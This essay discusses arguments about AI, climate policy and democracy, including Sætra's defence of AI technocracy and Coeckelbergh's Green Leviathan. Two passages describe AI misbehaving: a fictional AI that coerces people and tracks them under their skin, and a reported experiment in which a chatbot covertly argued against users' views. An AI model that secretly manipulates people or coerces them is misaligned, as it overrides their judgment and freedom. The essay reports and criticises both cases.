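# Coeckelbergh and Sætra on Climate Change, AI and the Choice Between Technocracy and Democracy

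## What the 2023 paper asks and the dilemma it sets out

*Climate change and the political pathways of AI* is an article by the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh and the political scientist Henrik Skaug Sætra about what may happen to democracy when governments use artificial intelligence to help address climate change. It appeared in November 2023 in the peer-reviewed journal *Technology in Society* (volume 75, article 102406), with the subtitle "The technocracy-democracy dilemma in light of artificial intelligence and human agency". Coeckelbergh is Professor of Philosophy of Media and Technology at the University of Vienna and a member of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. The article lists Sætra's affiliation as Østfold University College in Norway, and he has since become associate professor of sustainable digitalisation at the University of Oslo. The description of the article below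 is based on its abstract, and the surrounding arguments come from other works.

Coeckelbergh and Sætra start from the common beliefs that AI has a large effect on politics and democracy and that it can help solve major social and environmental problems, including climate change. Together, these beliefs raise a problem, because a government that uses AI to cut emissions may also be changing how it governs.

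To connect climate change and AI, Coeckelbergh and Sætra use a technocracy-democracy dilemma, the apparent choice between effective climate policy made by experts or AI and policy that citizens control. They also use the idea of critical junctures from political science. They identify two "political pathways" of AI, meaning directions in which its use may take a political system, and criticise the assumptions behind both. They do not name the pathways in the paper's abstract, though the title suggests that one leads towards technocracy and the other towards democracy.

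Coeckelbergh and Sætra want this framework to raise further issues. One is how human expertise compares with artificial intelligence. Climate policy already relies on climatologists and energy economists, so an AI that outperformed these experts would displace them before it displaced voters. Another is techno-solutionism, the habit of treating social and political problems as technical ones that technology can solve. They also ask which level of governance should deal with AI and climate change. A city council, a national parliament and a UN climate summit could all claim a say, and an ordinary citizen has far more influence over the council than over the summit.

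### What AI does for the climate, and what it emits

Very little of AI's current climate work resembles governing. *AI for Climate Governance* (2025) lists weather forecasting, farming, monitoring deforestation and tracking carbon emissions. Coeckelbergh (2020) had already noted in *AI for climate* that governments were interested in such uses and that Microsoft, Amazon and Google had begun to invest in programs to develop them.

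The best recent figures concern energy and come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises states on energy policy. The uses described in the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) are mostly industrial. AI monitors grids and transformers so that operators can prevent failures, and it helps them get more out of existing lines, which reduces the need for slow and costly new ones. In energy-intensive industries, better-tuned production could cut energy costs by 3 to 10 percentage points. The agency estimates that well-documented uses could save more than 13 exajoules by 2035, about 3% of the world's final energy consumption. The energy sector is some way from reaching that potential, and energy companies told the agency that their biggest obstacle was a lack of digital skills.

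AI also uses a great deal of electricity. Data centres consumed 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025. That was about 1.7% of world consumption, which the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate as power systems adjust* (2026) puts at 28,600 TWh. Data centres also do ordinary computing, but AI is the fastest-growing part of their consumption. AI-focused centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than the year before, against a 17% rise for data centres as a whole. The IEA projects that data centres will consume 950 TWh in 2030 and that their emissions will double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, still only about 2% of the electricity sector's emissions.

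The agency's newer World Energy Outlook includes projections for a nearer date, 2030. Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, reports this increase and large regional differences in the energy sources behind it. By 2030, natural gas is expected to supply around 60% of the electricity for large data centres in the United States, and coal nearly half of the energy for AI data centres in China. In the European Union, renewables are expected to cover around 70% of data centres' needs.

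AI's potential energy saving of 13 exajoules, or roughly 3,600 TWh, is nearly four times what all data centres are expected to consume in 2030. But the saving may never happen, while demand is already growing. The comparison also leaves out AI's effect on the rest of the economy. The IEA estimates that economic growth driven by AI could raise world energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035, and an increase at the upper end would cancel the whole saving. It also found that energy policies and technologies affect demand much more than this extra growth does. Whether AI saves more energy than it uses therefore depends heavily on what governments decide, which is one reason it matters who makes those decisions.

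### Technocracy and its relatives

*A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence* (Sætra, 2020) uses "technocracy" for rule by experts in science and technology who hold power because of their expertise. This is narrower than the common use of the word for any rule by experts, and it excludes experts in politics. Rule by people with a particular knowledge of politics, including its history and economics, is called epistocracy, and Plato and John Stuart Mill each proposed a version of it. Meritocracy is usually tied to general mental ability rather than to particular knowledge.

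In a technocracy, for example, climate scientists and energy modellers would set the rate of a carbon tax. In an epistocracy, people who had passed an exam in political history and economics might set it, or their votes might count for more. In a meritocracy, the cleverest people available would set it, and a physicist would have no stronger claim than an equally clever classicist. In a democracy, citizens or their representatives would set it, with as much or as little advice as they liked.

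In the technocracy that Sætra has in mind, politicians or the people decide what a good society would be, and technocrats work out the policies to achieve it and put them into effect. He contrasts this with an older conception, in which experts take political power to build the good society themselves. His "AI technocracy" follows the first model, except that society gives AI, instead of human experts, the authority to form policy.

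Goals and means are hard to separate, as Sætra grants, because technical issues are also political. People vote on whether to reach a goal such as net zero by 2050 with nuclear power stations, wind farms or less flying, even though this seems like a choice of means.

Sætra also observes that technocracy tends to flourish in times of panic and great crisis, when the need for efficient policy is most pressing and obvious. Many people would consider climate change such a crisis.

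### Critical junctures

Political scientists who study institutions often divide history into long periods in which little changes and short ones, called critical junctures, in which a great deal could. Capoccia and Kelemen (2007), in *The Study of Critical Junctures*, define these as relatively short periods in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect the outcome. They are short relative to what comes after, so a decade can be a critical juncture for something that happens a century later, but hardly for something that happens the following year.

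During a juncture, the usual constraints loosen, so powerful actors have more options and each choice matters more. Afterwards the constraints tighten again, and the chosen option becomes steadily harder to reverse because other institutions develop around it. This is called path dependence.

Capoccia and Kelemen point out, for example, that a few political decisions, made while the matter was still open, settled which side of the road much of Europe drives on. After some years of uncertainty in France, an official rule introduced in Paris in 1794 required traffic to keep right, and Napoleon's conquests then spread the French standard to Belgium, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Germany, Poland and beyond. Economists have instead explained such conventions by the small choices of many drivers, with everyone else following once enough of them happen to keep to one side.

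There is a case that climate change and AI together make a juncture of this kind. An emergency makes governments willing to consider measures they would normally refuse, and a new technology adds options. The choices could also be hard to undo. A ministry that hands its modelling and planning to an AI system will stop training people to do that work, and ten years later it may have nobody left who could take the work back.

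The definition also gives some reasons to doubt that the climate crisis is a critical juncture. Climate change is slow and cumulative, and for Capoccia and Kelemen a cause that builds up until it crosses a threshold produces a tipping point, not a critical juncture. They also insist that a juncture is always a juncture for a particular institution. The plausible candidate is therefore the narrower period in which governments settle what authority AI will have over climate policy.

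Even that period may not exist. Sætra worries about "AI creep", in which AI spreads almost unnoticed into one area of government after another until a society has an AI technocracy that nobody designed or voted for. This process resembles the economists' story of the drivers more than the decree of 1794. If creep is the better description, no parliament will ever make the choice, and people who wait for one to do so will miss the change.

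A critical juncture need not end in change, either. Capoccia and Kelemen include cases in which an institution nearly broke down and then recovered, as some European democracies did between the wars. A democracy that considered handing climate policy to machines and decided against it could still have been through a critical juncture.

### The dilemma, premise by premise

The following is a reconstruction of the dilemma from the terms Coeckelbergh and Sætra use, and the wording of the premises is not theirs.

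1. Climate change is urgent and complex. Delay adds to the warming, and a serious measure against it touches energy, farming, transport and trade at once.
2. Democracies are slow. Elections come every few years, while the benefits of cutting emissions arrive over decades and go partly to people who cannot vote in them.
3. Experts or AI could make better climate decisions than democratic politics does.
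4. Handing them the decision takes it out of citizens' control.

If all four premises are true, a society has to give up either good climate policy or control by its citizens. The choice is hard only for people who value both. Someone who cares only about the climate can accept every premise and welcome the resulting authoritarian ruler, possibly an AI, that enforces climate goals. Coeckelbergh calls this ruler the Green Leviathan, after the all-powerful sovereign in Thomas Hobbes's political philosophy.

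Everyone else has to reject at least one of the claims that create the dilemma. Rejecting the urgency of climate change would remove the dilemma, but it would require denying the science, which neither democrats nor technocrats need to do.

Defenders of democracy can dispute that democracies are slow, a claim that can be tested by comparing their climate record with that of autocracies. Or they can dispute that experts or AI would decide better, using several of the traditional arguments against technocracy that Sætra collects. One is that experts have interests and biases of their own. Another is that citizens who reason together may reach better decisions than a committee of specialists. A third, from the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that no small group can gather the knowledge that individuals have of their own affairs, although Hayek's followers conclude from it that power should go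 to markets, which is not quite what a democrat wants. Sætra thinks that several of the traditional arguments apply more easily to human experts than to computers, but adds that human faults such as bias often reappear in algorithms.

The claim about better decisions is also ambiguous. "Better" could mean cutting a given amount of emissions at the lowest cost, which a machine might plausibly do better than a parliament. It could also mean dividing that cost fairly between commuters, farmers and steelworkers, and no amount of computing power can settle what is fair. The evidence on AI's climate uses covers only small parts of the first task. For example, software that runs a grid more efficiently may not be able to write an energy policy. A better policy would not necessarily be carried out faster either, because much of the delay comes after the decision, in getting permits, building power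 lines and winning over the people who live beside them.

Defenders of rule by experts or AI need to keep the claim about better decisions, so they have to attack the last premise, that delegation ends citizens' control. Sætra did this in 2020, with a thought experiment about a "magical decision box" that makes excellent policy in ways nobody understands. He argued that citizens keep the control that matters if they set the goals and can take the power back. Many countries that call themselves democracies already delegate power in this way by letting an independent central bank set interest rates.

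How far the comparison holds depends on whether the state can take the power back in practice. A parliament can rewrite the law that governs its central bank, and many economists outside the bank understand what it does. A state that had let an AI run its climate policy for twenty years might keep the same legal right but have no one who understood the policy well enough to use it.

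## Sætra's 2020 argument for letting AI make policy

In *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, published in June 2020, Sætra examined whether the objections that political theorists would raise are strong enough to rule out government by AI. He tested them on an extreme case of AI technocracy, a highly automated system that people cannot easily understand. The paper is not about climate change.

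He also refused to assume that democracy is good in itself. On that assumption, any challenge to democracy is bad by definition, and nobody has to explain why democracy is worth having. According to a University of Oslo summary of a later lecture, he thinks people who value democracy may need new and stronger defences of it.

### The three premises

The argument has three premises, here slightly reworded:

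1. Policies should be judged by a society's fundamental moral values, and finding those values is the first purpose of politics.
2. A society should implement the policies that are best by this standard.
3. AI is better than humans at finding and enacting the best policies in certain areas of science, engineering and complex social and economic affairs.

Sætra draws the preliminary conclusion that AI should have the power to find policies and put them into effect.

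Someone who thinks that citizens have a right to make their own mistakes would reject the second premise. And even if all three premises are true, a parliament could ask an AI for the best policy and then vote on it. Sætra grants that computers could help human decision-makers, but he examines replacing them. To justify giving an AI authority instead of an advisory role, a defender has to add that politicians would too often ignore its advice. That is plausible for climate policy, since economists have recommended carbon taxes for decades and many parliaments have declined to pass them.

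### The experiments behind the third premise

Sætra cites two early experiments as signs that AI could make policy. In the first, *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020), an AI system designed income taxes for a small simulated economy. Simulated workers with different skills gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for money. The AI system, called the planner, sets a tax rate for each income bracket, and the revenue is shared equally among the workers. The workers learn by trial and error to earn as much as possible after tax for the least effort, while the planner learns the same way to set rates that balance equality and productivity.

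The planner's taxes improved that balance by 16% compared with existing approaches. One of these, the economist Emmanuel Saez's framework, derives the best rates from the distribution of incomes and how strongly earnings respond to tax. The planner set a higher top rate and larger subsidies for low earners. Its taxes also remained effective when workers learned to lower their bills by shifting income between tax years.

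The advantage was smaller with real people. When Zheng and colleagues paid participants on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to play the workers, the AI's taxes balanced equality and productivity about as well as Saez's did, though the AI's taxes scored higher on a measure of welfare that gives more weight to the poor. In *The AI Economist* (2021), a later version, the AI's advantage over Saez's taxes was also smaller in a larger economy, falling from over 12% with four workers to 8.6% with ten. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend or to show how the AI's taxes would perform in an economy the size of a country's.

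The project also directly compares AI with human expertise. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) report in the journal version of *The AI Economist* that, in a simple one-step economy, the AI arrived at the same tax policy that Saez had derived mathematically. It did better only in economies that ran over time and in which workers traded with each other, which his model leaves out. So Saez was right within his assumptions, and the AI could drop some of them. But people had built the simulation and chosen what the AI should maximise, and they warned against applying the conclusions to the real world.

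The second experiment concerned a much smaller decision. 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, passes surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations that serve people in need. Its dispatchers often chose recipients for convenience, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) asked a group of 23 donors, volunteers, staff members and representatives of recipient organisations to design an algorithm that would recommend recipients. Fifteen of the 23 completed every individual session over a year.

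Participants compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in, for example, distance, local poverty and the time since their last donation. A program used their answers to learn a model of each person's priorities. Participants could also write their own scoring rules and keep whichever model represented them better. For every new donation, each model ranks the recipients, and the Borda rule combines the rankings. If there are ten recipients, the first in each ranking gets nine points, the second gets eight and the last gets none. The recipient with the most points overall is ranked first.

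When tested on past donations, the algorithm distributed food more equitably than the dispatchers had, with no loss of efficiency. Sætra writes that it increased efficiency, which slightly overstates what Lee and colleagues report. The clients who eat the food took no part, though staff from the organisations that serve them represented their interests. The algorithm only advises a human dispatcher, so the case is weaker evidence for government by algorithm than for ordinary people's ability to shape one.

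### The magical decision box

Sætra did not think that the AI of 2020 could support a full technocracy. He wrote that readers could consider the paper null and void if AI never became good enough. He replaced AI with a "magical decision box" in his argument so that he could focus on the politics rather than the technology.

A society discovers a box of unknown origin. People give it goals and constraints, and it returns decisions. In rigorous tests it makes significantly better policy than human experts, and nobody has found a major error. But nobody can work out how it reached a decision, even afterwards. Should the society use it?

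Sætra argues that we could trust a black box to make policy if God had made it. He compares this trust to Leibniz's view that a good and all-knowing God must have created the best possible world, even if parts of it look bad to us. AI's makers are neither perfectly good nor all-knowing. Their values influence what they build, and most of them want to make a profit, so putting AI in power partly means putting them in power.

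The thought experiment also assumes that the box will continue to be right, which a real society would struggle to establish. Tests can only cover problems like those a society has already faced, and climate policy involves unprecedented conditions. Sætra himself mentions that many machine-learning models trained on normal behaviour ran into trouble when Covid-19 changed how people behaved.

Sætra calls his defence "shallow" for two reasons. First, the three premises do not establish the conclusion until the objections to it are answered. Second, even with those answers, he leaves out much, including bias, discrimination, liberty, and whether optimisation can solve "wicked" political problems.

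### Five objections and his replies

The first objection draws on Aristotle, who called humans political animals. If people need to take part in politics to flourish, better policy might not make up for losing the chance to do so. Sætra replies that Aristotle also ranked the philosopher's life above the statesman's, and that few citizens take much part in politics today. He adds that people might find it easier to take part in a politics about fundamental values than in one about the details of policy. He concedes that this may not be the full participation that, according to the objection, people need.

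A related worry is that people will not regard a government as legitimate if they have no part in it. Sætra notes that not everyone ties legitimacy to participation. For Hobbes it came from a social contract that gives people security, and on an instrumental view democracy matters only if it produces better results. He also argues that an AI technocracy would make citizens more equal than any democracy does, because everyone could debate society's direction and no one could make policy. This argument is weak, since the subjects of an absolute monarch are equal in much the same way. His better reply is that citizens could help design the system, as they did in Pittsburgh.

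A third objection is that politics involves moral decisions, which machines perhaps cannot make. Sætra takes this to mean that computers should never make decisions affecting people's wellbeing, which he finds absurd because it would rule out self-driving cars and even brake assistance. He adds that a machine without morals cannot be morally corrupted, and that nobody tests politicians for morality before they take office. These replies do not answer a narrower version of the objection. Someone could accept machines controlling brakes but not tax policy, because everyone agrees on what brakes are for, whereas people disagree about what a tax system is for.

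The fourth objection is that people cannot control what they do not understand. Sætra answers that politicians already rely on experts whose reasoning they cannot follow, and that they can judge an AI by its results, as they would judge the box. The philosopher John Danaher, a critic of rule by algorithms, or "algocracy", rejects this kind of answer because he thinks the existing opacity of government is no reason to accept more serious opacity. Sætra responds that he is describing a system that may improve on the present one, not an ideal system, and that he would welcome the change if policy got better and nothing else got worse.

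That response assumes that nothing else gets worse, but Danaher argues that opacity does. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, a reply to Danaher, argues instead that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of obligations towards the public. Climate policy is also hard to judge by its results. A new tax shows some of its effects within a few years, but the benefits of an emissions plan arrive over decades, when it may be too late to act on the results, and nobody can observe what would have happened under a different plan.

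The last objection concerns accountability. Politicians answer for their civil servants because they control them, but they would not control an AI technocrat in the same way. Sætra suggests making the producers of the AI legally responsible, or setting up a human council to supervise it and set its direction. Either would give citizens someone to blame. But the council might not be able to tell that a policy was going wrong, and Sætra accepts that few people have the skills for such work. He therefore makes the council and the education of the population preconditions of an AI technocracy.

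### The preconditions

Sætra concludes that the five objections do not defeat AI technocracy, provided certain conditions hold. Humans must democratically decide society's fundamental values and goals. This could mean keeping representative democracy but giving it less to decide, or, more radically, using new technology to let many more people take part directly. People must also supervise the system, watching for bias, discrimination and other unintended effects. Finally, there must be a backup in case the AI fails or citizens want to reduce its role.

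The backup may be the hardest of these to keep, because a state could easily lose the skills it had handed over. It would have to go on paying experts whose advice it did not normally use, and governments looking for savings would be tempted to lay them off.

### Separating values from technique

The first condition works only if citizens can decide on the values and leave the technical questions to the AI. A hypothetical climate case shows why this is difficult.

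Suppose that a parliament tells an AI to cut emissions while protecting the poor, and the AI finds two packages. Package A cuts 50 million tonnes a year and costs the poorest fifth of households 4% of their income. Package B cuts 45 million tonnes and costs them 1%. To choose, the AI must weigh emissions against hardship. If each percentage point of lost income offsets *w* million tonnes of cuts, package A scores 50 − 4*w* and package B scores 45 − *w*, so B wins once *w* exceeds 5/3. For example, A wins by 46 to 44 if *w* is 1, but B wins by 43 to 42 if *w* is 2. Whoever sets *w* therefore decides the policy, and climate science cannot determine the right value.

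Parliament's instruction sounded like a statement of values but did not specify *w*. A defender of AI technocracy can say that *w* is a value, so citizens should set it. But a real plan would need many numbers like this, including ones for jobs in coal regions or people not yet born, and most voters have no figure in mind until they see what it would lead to. Parliament could avoid the numbers by looking at both packages and picking one, but then parliament would be making the policy and the AI would only be advising it.

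Collecting citizens' own values for *w* does not settle which package to choose either. Suppose that five citizens choose 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 5. Three of them prefer package A, so it would win under either majority voting or the Borda rule. But the average of the five numbers is 2, and an AI that used the average would choose package B. Deciding whether to count votes or average the numbers is also political, although in practice the decision might be made in a line of code that voters never see.

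Sætra takes his point that technical issues are political from the Norwegian philosopher Arne Næss, and this is why he calls a system that delegates technical decisions to computers a technocracy. But this point also counts against his replies to the first two objections, because if technical issues are political, citizens who settle only the fundamental values have given up a large part of politics.

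### AI in actual government decisions

Some newer experiments use a language model as the planner. *TaxAgent* (2025) compared one such planner with three other tax systems, including Saez's framework, in a simulated economy. The planner achieved the best social outcome, increasing equality without much loss of productivity. *Deep mechanism design*, also from 2025, discusses a planner that could use rewards and penalties to stop people from taking too much of a shared resource, such as fish stocks. Cutting emissions is a similar problem on a far larger scale. This work adds a little support to the third premise, but success in a simulation doesn't show that such a planner would succeed in a real country.

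Governments have used AI in individual decisions for years, and Sætra mentions bail, social benefits and detecting tax evasion. Albania appeared to go much further in September 2025, when Prime Minister Edi Rama presented an AI system called Diella as a minister. Semafor's *Albania appoints first AI minister to oversee public procurement* (2025) reported that Diella would award all public tenders to prevent corruption.

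But Albania's constitution requires ministers to be natural persons, and the list of ministers that the president approved did not include Diella. A decree instead made Rama responsible for the "establishment and functioning of the virtual minister", according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). Making a politician responsible for the machine is a third answer to the accountability objection. A month after the announcement, DW found no evidence that Diella had a real role in decisions.

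Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the relevant parts of the decrees. A majority of the court rejected the request on 8 October 2026. The court said in its announcement, printed in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026), that using a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers. In its full reasons, published a month later, the court described Diella as an instrument for processing procurement data, not a minister or ministry in the legal sense, according to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026). It left the decrees in force because they legally affected only Rama and created no new powers. Two judges dissented and would have struck down the provisions as unconstitutional.

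So Albania has not formally given an AI system the power to decide. Its government now describes its new procurement model in similar terms. In the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, technology supports every stage of the process while humans still make the decisions. Rama said in the same document that the government was ready to start building the new electronic system.

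Rama also said that Diella would oversee the drafting of technical specifications, the calculation of price limits and the evaluation of bids. An official who then signs off a tender still makes the decision in law, but may have little left to decide. It also matters who made Diella. 24 Orë's *OCCRP*, which relays a report by the investigative network of that name, describes the agency that created it as under investigation over rigged tenders.

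## Coeckelbergh on freedom and green authoritarian rule

Liberty, which Sætra left out of his defence of AI technocracy, is Coeckelbergh's main subject in three works on AI and climate change: the 2020 article *AI for climate*, the book *Green Leviathan or the Poetics of Political Liberty* (2021) and the essay *Freedom in the Anthropocene* (2023). In the book, he asks how much freedom people can keep in a climate crisis and what kind of freedom they should want.

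### The case for a Green Leviathan

The case for authoritarian climate rule begins with free-riding. A country that cuts its emissions pays the full cost, but the whole world shares the benefit, so each country is tempted to leave the work to others. Coeckelbergh thinks today's mainly national institutions are inadequate to prevent this.

Suppose ten equal countries can each cut their emissions at a cost of 3 units. Each cut is worth 1 unit to every country, including the one that makes it. If all ten cut, each gains 10 − 3 = 7 units. But whatever the others do, a country that cuts gets back only 1 of the 3 units it spends, so it is 2 units better off not cutting. If every country reasons this way, none cuts and none gains anything.

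Hobbes defended his Leviathan with a similar argument about individuals, who he thought would live in violent chaos without a government. The Green Leviathan would rule over countries as well as individuals. In this argument, AI could help a green world government or take over from it, because the problem may be too complex for human intelligence alone.

Coeckelbergh sets out this argument to resist it, and it has some obvious gaps. The ten countries free-ride even though they understand their situation, and a cleverer adviser would not change what they save by refusing. An AI could stop them only if they gave it the power to punish them, and countries willing to do that could sign a binding treaty instead. The example doesn't call for an absolute ruler either, because any penalty above 2 units would be enough, and the body that imposed it would need no authority over anything else.

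Coeckelbergh opens the book with a short story about life under such a ruler. A man leaves prison 20 years after his ecoterrorist group blew up an oil tanker. The city is green and full of birds, and climate change is under control. Then he learns that he must keep the tracking device under his skin, because everyone now has to have one. The new order regards most people as too stupid and lazy to regulate themselves, so an AI controls their water use, food and transport, using force when it can't nudge them.

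In the 2023 essay, Coeckelbergh compares this AI to the Grand Inquisitor in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, who thinks free will is a burden that the Church should lift from people. He calls the scenario science fiction and uses it to show a conflict that real climate policy also faces. He worries more about people than machines, and said in an interview that the danger lies in people who might use AI to dominate others, according to INQUIRER.net's *AI development must be guided by global unity, ethics* (2024).

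Leaving everyone alone would not protect freedom either. In another of the book's scenarios, unregulated companies use AI to manipulate people into consuming more, which harms the climate and makes them less free.

### Coercion, nudging and two kinds of freedom

Coeckelbergh uses the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between negative and positive freedom. People have negative freedom to the extent that nobody interferes with what they want to do, and positive freedom to the extent that they are their own masters and make their own decisions.

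Coercion threatens negative freedom. If a government restricts petrol cars, for example, some people can no longer drive the car they want. Nudging steers behaviour by changing how choices are presented, without forbidding any. A supermarket might put low-carbon products on its most prominent shelves. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea, call it libertarian paternalism because shoppers can still buy whatever they like.

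Coeckelbergh objects that nudging threatens positive freedom because it exploits people's biases, bypasses their reasoning, and lets somebody else decide what their better selves would want. He thinks AI is an excellent tool for this kind of influence, and gives Amazon's recommendations as an example.

Coeckelbergh's objection to nudging seems to apply most strongly to nudges that are secret and targeted at individuals. A canteen has to list its dishes in some order. If it lists the vegetarian ones first and a sign explains why, diners can consider the reason and reject it. A shopper has no such chance if an AI learns when she is tired and shows her the low-carbon option at that moment without telling her why.

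Coeckelbergh writes that some combination of coercion and nudging seems necessary, because climate change will get worse if people just do what they want. The description of his research project, the University of Vienna's *Artificial Intelligence and Climate Change*, goes further and presents enforcing restrictions and nudging as the only effective ways to use AI against climate change. That claim is too strong, because software that gets more out of existing power lines, one of the uses the IEA describes, neither enforces restrictions nor nudges people.

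### Open and covert persuasion

In *AI for climate*, Coeckelbergh suggests that covert manipulation may have no place in a liberal democracy, and asks what happens if open argument fails to persuade people to act. He calls this a tricky problem, but it is only a problem if covert influence would work better than argument.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, compared covert and open AI persuasion. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot. People in one of these groups then each had one conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

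Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a two-answer question about the policy, these effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

This is evidence against using secret persuasion to build support for climate laws, although the policy in the experiment was economic. It is less relevant to nudging, which usually aims at behaviour and can work without changing anyone's mind, as when a shopper picks up the product at eye level.

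Open persuasion has its own limits. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla point out that chatbots can't force people into a conversation. Its effects also fade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues measured an effect of 12.9 percentage points immediately after a conversation with an AI, but only 1.9 points when they contacted the participants again in September 2026. Scimex's *Can ChatGPT turn a climate change sceptic around?* describes Australian research in which conversations with ChatGPT changed some sceptics' views, but the effects were small and inconsistent and tended to shrink over time.

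One difficulty is that people have many different reservations about climate change. In *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues*, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) asked people for their main one, and 1,947 of them gave an answer. The most common, that climate change has natural causes, accounted for only 15%. Another 10% felt overwhelmed by the problem, and 8% worried about the economic consequences of climate policies. An AI can correct a mistake about what causes climate change, but a worker who expects to lose her job because of a climate policy may need the policy to change.

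### The middle way

Coeckelbergh offers two ways to avoid choosing between laissez-faire and authoritarian rule. The simpler one is to reject the choice as false, since some European states already restrict freedom with environmental regulation and still leave their citizens plenty of it. He concedes that defining how much restriction is enough is a huge challenge, especially globally, where political cultures and values differ more.

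This works better within countries than between them. A European state can regulate its own companies because it already has courts and inspectors. No global institution has comparable power, and the argument for a Green Leviathan starts from that fact. Ritter (2022), in *Freedom in the Age of Climate Change*, a largely favourable review of the book, asks whether strong and democratic global institutions are politically possible. Coeckelbergh himself asks how anyone could organise democracy on a global scale when some countries are not democracies.

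The ten-country example suggests that something less than a world government could help. If four countries bind one another to cut emissions, each gains 4 − 3 = 1 instead of 0. The other six gain 4 each without cutting emissions. Coeckelbergh says that when some states act and others free-ride, the result is neither effective nor fair. This arrangement is certainly unfair, but it achieves four cuts instead of none. The four would still need a way to hold one another to the agreement, because a member that left while the other three carried on would gain 3 instead of 1. The European Union can enforce rules on its members in roughly this way, without being a Leviathan.

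Any wider agreement would also have to settle how much each state should contribute. Coeckelbergh thinks it fair that the states with the most impact on the climate act first and contribute more. People who lack clean water or live with malaria may have more urgent priorities, and he warns that AI for climate could look to them like a "neo-colonial hobby".

### Freedom as the ability to live well

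Coeckelbergh's more ambitious solution is to rethink freedom. He draws on the capabilities approach of the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who judge freedom by what people are actually able to do with their lives. Important capabilities include living a long life, living with others and taking part in politics. Coeckelbergh calls this kind of freedom relational, because it depends on other people and on the environment.

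On this view, a restriction can make people freer. Suppose a city closes its centre to most cars and runs more buses. Drivers lose some negative freedom, but a child with asthma can now play outside, and a pensioner who can't drive can get to the shops. They weren't able to do these things before, even though no law stopped them.

Coeckelbergh adds an argument from Marx, who held that people with the same formal freedoms can have very different amounts of power. Some people benefit from the activities that warm the planet, while others suffer the effects and can do little about them. He thinks the second group could become a "climate proletariat" and rebel. To make people free in the fuller sense, societies would have to redistribute the benefits and risks of climate change and AI, or perhaps adopt a different economic system.

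But a richer idea of freedom does not settle who decides. The Green Leviathan could also claim to promote capabilities, since its subjects breathe clean air and may live longer. It denies them a say in politics, but capabilities can conflict, and somebody has to decide how many years of life political participation is worth. Coeckelbergh wants people to negotiate this democratically. He also suggests that the ideal could guide software development, but then programmers might end up making the choice, as they might with the weight *w* in the example with the two emissions packages.

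His view of freedom is also hard to reconcile with his objection to nudging. He complains that nudgers claim to know what is good for other people, but a government that promotes the good life could easily make the same claim. According to Ritter, Coeckelbergh's safeguard comes from the American philosopher John Dewey, who saw democracy as "organized intelligence". Citizens find out what benefits everyone by imagining and trying out solutions together. This is a reasonable answer, but it relies mostly on democracy and little on the new definition of freedom.

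The philosopher Břetislav Horyna is more critical in his 2025 review of the Czech translation, *Zelený Leviathan aneb Poetika politické svobody*. He finds the emphasis on relations unclear, because everything in society and nature has relations, and he objects that Coeckelbergh's habit of looking for a third way overlooks other options. He also thinks the book largely neglects corporate capitalism, in which the powerful rule for their own good without claiming to know what is best for everyone else. Coeckelbergh does describe manipulation by companies in his first chapter, so this last criticism is partly about emphasis. But his middle way is mostly about how far governments should go, and a government that fully respected freedom could still leave the companies that own the AI with power over its citizens.

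### The drive for control

Coeckelbergh also objects to using AI to manage the planet even if it would leave people free. He connects the Anthropocene, the period in which humanity has become a geological force, to a modern desire to control everything through science and technology. He describes a circle in which people treat each new problem as a lack of control and respond with more technology. Using AI to manage the planet would continue this circle. His main complaint about techno-solutionism is that the hope that technology will solve climate change distracts people from its social and political side. In 2020 he suggested that it might be better for humans to loosen their grip on the earth, though he admitted that the idea needed more discussion.

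However, declining to use effective tools also harms people. Coeckelbergh's own examples of vulnerable people include Pacific islanders threatened by flooding and people in regions with long droughts. If AI can predict a flood or drought earlier, a government that refuses to use it gives these people less time to prepare. Letting go would also not remove the carbon dioxide already in the air.

The argument about control also fits some technologies much better than others. Geoengineering, or deliberate intervention in the climate, extends human control over nature. A flood warning helps people move to safety without altering the river. Software that helps a grid run on wind power gives engineers more control over their machines, but it also lets them burn less coal and so disturb the atmosphere less. Coeckelbergh accepts many such uses, and in the same 2020 article he calls AI for climate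 an excellent idea.

The appeal to victims also has limits, because defenders of a Green Leviathan would make it too. If a flood forecast could save people, that is a good reason to use it. But to justify obeying an AI, its defenders would have to show that saving lives requires giving the AI authority rather than just taking its advice.

### Freedom and democracy are different tests

In these works, Coeckelbergh's dilemma is between freedom and authoritarian rule, whereas the one in his 2023 paper with Sætra is between democracy and technocracy. The two dilemmas are easy to confuse, but freedom depends on what a policy does to people and democracy depends on who makes it, so a policy can satisfy either one without the other.

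Voters could approve, in a fair referendum, a compulsory app that tracks everything they buy and blocks any purchase that would take them over a personal carbon limit. The policy would be democratic, since citizens made it and could repeal it, but it would still violate freedom by monitoring and coercing everyone, including those who voted against it.

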